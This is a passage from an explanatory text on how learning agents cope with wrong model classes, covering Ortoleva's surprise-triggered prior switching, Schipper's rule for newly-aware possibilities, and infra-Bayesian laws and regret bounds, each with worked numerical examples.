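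Putnam's argument still holds, because the class built with a reflective oracle contains every computable strategy but not every limit-computable one, so its mixture can't learn some sequences. Another impossibility result depends on adding a small random amount to each payoff, so that exact ties between actions have probability zero and rational players have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class excludes arbitrary real-valued payoffs, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to produce exact ties.

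A more serious difficulty is that all the players must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, though they speculate it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The construction proves that mutually consistent beliefs are possible over a very large class, but it doesn't explain how separate agents would come to share them.

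### Noticing that a model is wrong

An agent can't tell from its posterior weights alone that its whole class is wrong. The weights always sum to 1, so some candidates can get high weight even if all of them predict badly. The agent therefore needs a test that does more than compare its candidates with each other.

Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, a working paper published in final form in 2012, proposes a test based on surprise. The agent has several possible priors and a second-order prior, which gives the probability that each of them is the right one to use. It acts on the most probable prior alone. When it learns that an event has occurred, it does one of two things:

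- If its current prior gave the event a probability above a threshold ε, it conditions that prior on the event as usual.
- Otherwise, it updates the second-order prior by Bayes' rule, selects the prior that is now most probable, and conditions that one on the event.

Suppose an investor gives 90% probability to a model in which a financial crisis has a 1% chance each year, and 10% to a model in which the chance is 20%. Her threshold is 5%. She acts on the first model until a crisis happens. The models' updated probabilities are then proportional to 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the second has 69% and she switches to it. If crises in different years are independent, her probability of a crisis next year rises from 1% to 20%. A Bayesian who averaged the two models would have gone from 2.9% to 14.1%.

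A surprise doesn't always make the agent change its prior. If the investor had given the second model a probability of only 4% at the start, she would have kept the first, because it would still have been more probable after the crisis.

Ortoleva derives this rule from axioms about choice. The usual axioms include dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to follow the plans it made before the news arrived. Ortoleva replaces this with a condition that rules out circular reactions. Suppose that learning A would make the agent certain of B, learning B would make it certain of C, and learning C would make it certain of A. Its preferences must be the same after learning A as after learning C. If the agent is also dynamically consistent, ε can be set to zero. The agent then follows Bayes' rule after any event to which it gave positive probability, and Ortoleva's rule also specifies what it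 should do after an event to which it gave zero probability.

Abandoning dynamic consistency exposes the agent to combinations of bets that guarantee a loss. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2012) shows that these losses are small if the agent rarely replaces its model.

A fixed threshold works badly for an agent that tests its prior on a whole history. A fair coin gives any sequence of five tosses a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. An agent with a 5% threshold would reconsider the fair coin after five tosses, even if the coin was fair. It would need to test a summary of the data, such as the number of heads, or compare the prior with its rivals. Players in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* test their hypotheses only against their opponents' recent actions, and adopt a new hypothesis when one fails. Ortoleva notes that this earlier model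 doesn't specify how they should choose the new one.

Ortoleva's own rule does specify the replacement prior, but always chooses it from priors the agent already considered possible. The rule can therefore correct a bad choice within the class, but it can't add a missing hypothesis.

Schipper extends the rule to an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility. Ordinary conditioning can't represent this change, because being unaware of an event is different from giving it probability zero. An agent that gives an event probability zero would bet everything against that event, while an unaware agent has no view about the event or its opposite. In Schipper's version, the agent uses the ratio rule to extend every prior to the new possibility. It divides the second-order probability of each old prior among that prior's extensions, then picks the most probable extension.

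Any new idea makes the agent reconsider its prior, even if nothing surprising has happened and no threshold has been crossed. This seems reasonable for an idea that undermines the agent's whole way of thinking, which is the kind of case that interests Schipper. But the choice can depend on how the agent divides the probability, as in Schipper's earlier example with ten extensions. Schipper's rule also applies only after someone has supplied the new idea, so an agent can't use it to detect that an idea is missing.

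### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

An agent may not need to know the true environment if it can learn some facts about it and prepare for the worst in everything else. Ortoleva describes a cautious version of the agent that holds a set of priors and judges each option by its worst expected result across those priors. Infra-Bayesianism, associated with the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, builds a theory of learning on a similar idea.

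Its hypotheses are also called laws, and like Sunehag and Hutter's laws, they may describe only part of the environment, but other laws don't have to fill in the rest. For each situation and action, a law gives a set of permitted probability distributions for what happens next. For example, a law might require that a hot stove always burns the agent's hand but allow any weather. The agent imagines an adversary that knows its policy and chooses the most harmful distribution the law permits. A policy's regret under a law is its worst-case loss minus the lowest worst-case loss any policy can achieve. A class of laws is learnable if there are policies whose average regret per step goes to zero under every law in the class as γ approaches 1.

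If the true environment obeys a law, it is one of the options open to the imagined adversary. Therefore

actual loss ≤ lowest worst-case loss under the law + regret under the law

up to the usual averaging over time. The agent doesn't need the exact environment in its class, only a law that the environment obeys.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* reviews several results about which classes are learnable. One learnable class consists of laws with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does. A countable class is learnable if all of its finite subsets are. Traps can still make a class unlearnable, because any ordinary environment is also a law.

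The guarantee can be weak if no law in the class describes the environment closely. Suppose the agent loses 3 when it observes 1 and nothing when it observes 0. It loses 1 more by choosing action B than by choosing action A, and neither action affects the observations, so it should always choose A. One possible policy chooses B as long as the observations follow the alternating pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, and switches to A for good when the pattern breaks. Each law in the agent's class only limits the probability of observation 1, and the limits are the same at every step.

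If the upper limit is 0.9, the adversary can't keep the pattern going for long, and the agent plays B at most 19 times on average. If the upper limit is 1, the adversary could keep it going forever, and the agent's average loss would be 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 per step. But the adversary can do more harm by producing observation 1 every time, which makes the loss 3 per step. The policy therefore has almost no regret under any of these laws. Yet in an environment that does alternate, it plays B forever and loses 2.5 per step instead of 1.5. The only laws this environment obeys are those that permit every probability from 0 to 1, and these guarantee only a loss of at most about 3 per step.

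An ordinary agent whose class contains only coins can have the same fault. Under a fair coin, this policy plays B only twice on average, so its regret is tiny in that class too.

Laws have an advantage when they describe an environment only in part. Suppose observation 1 occurs at every step whose number has no square factor above 1, such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, and observation 0 occurs at all others. No model with finitely many states produces this sequence, but it satisfies a simple law under which every multiple of 4 or 9 brings a 0 and all other steps are left open. Under that law, the adversary can produce observation 1 in up to two thirds of steps, for an average cost of 2. The real sequence contains about 61% ones, so an agent that always plays A has an average cost of about 1.82. A policy with almost no regret under the law has an average cost of at most about 2, so it can play B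 in at most about 18% of steps.

Choosing the policy with the lowest average regret under a prior over laws doesn't remove the problem. In another example from the review, the observations spell out a Morse code message that promises the agent a large reward if it keeps taking the worse action for some time. The promise is false, and a new one follows. If the prior gives enough weight to laws under which such promises are true, and little to any other explanation of the messages, the agent can keep acting on them. The same can happen to an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent.

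Ordinary Bayesian mixtures can sometimes learn part of an environment outside their class. Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that if every second bit of a sequence is always the same, Solomonoff's mixture learns to predict those bits, even when no program can compute the others. They left open whether this also works when those bits are random with a fixed bias.

The review concludes that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents were still "pretty weak", though better than those of classical theory. An agent that prepares for the worst has particular trouble with good luck that none of its laws explains, since it has no reason to expect an adversary to be generous. One proposed remedy is a law that everything the agent doesn't understand lowers its reward by at most a certain amount on average. But such a law must specify the averaging period, and an environment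 with ever longer runs of good and bad luck eventually violates the law for any fixed period. If the period instead grows with the agent's patience, the law changes with γ, and the definition of learnability no longer applies.
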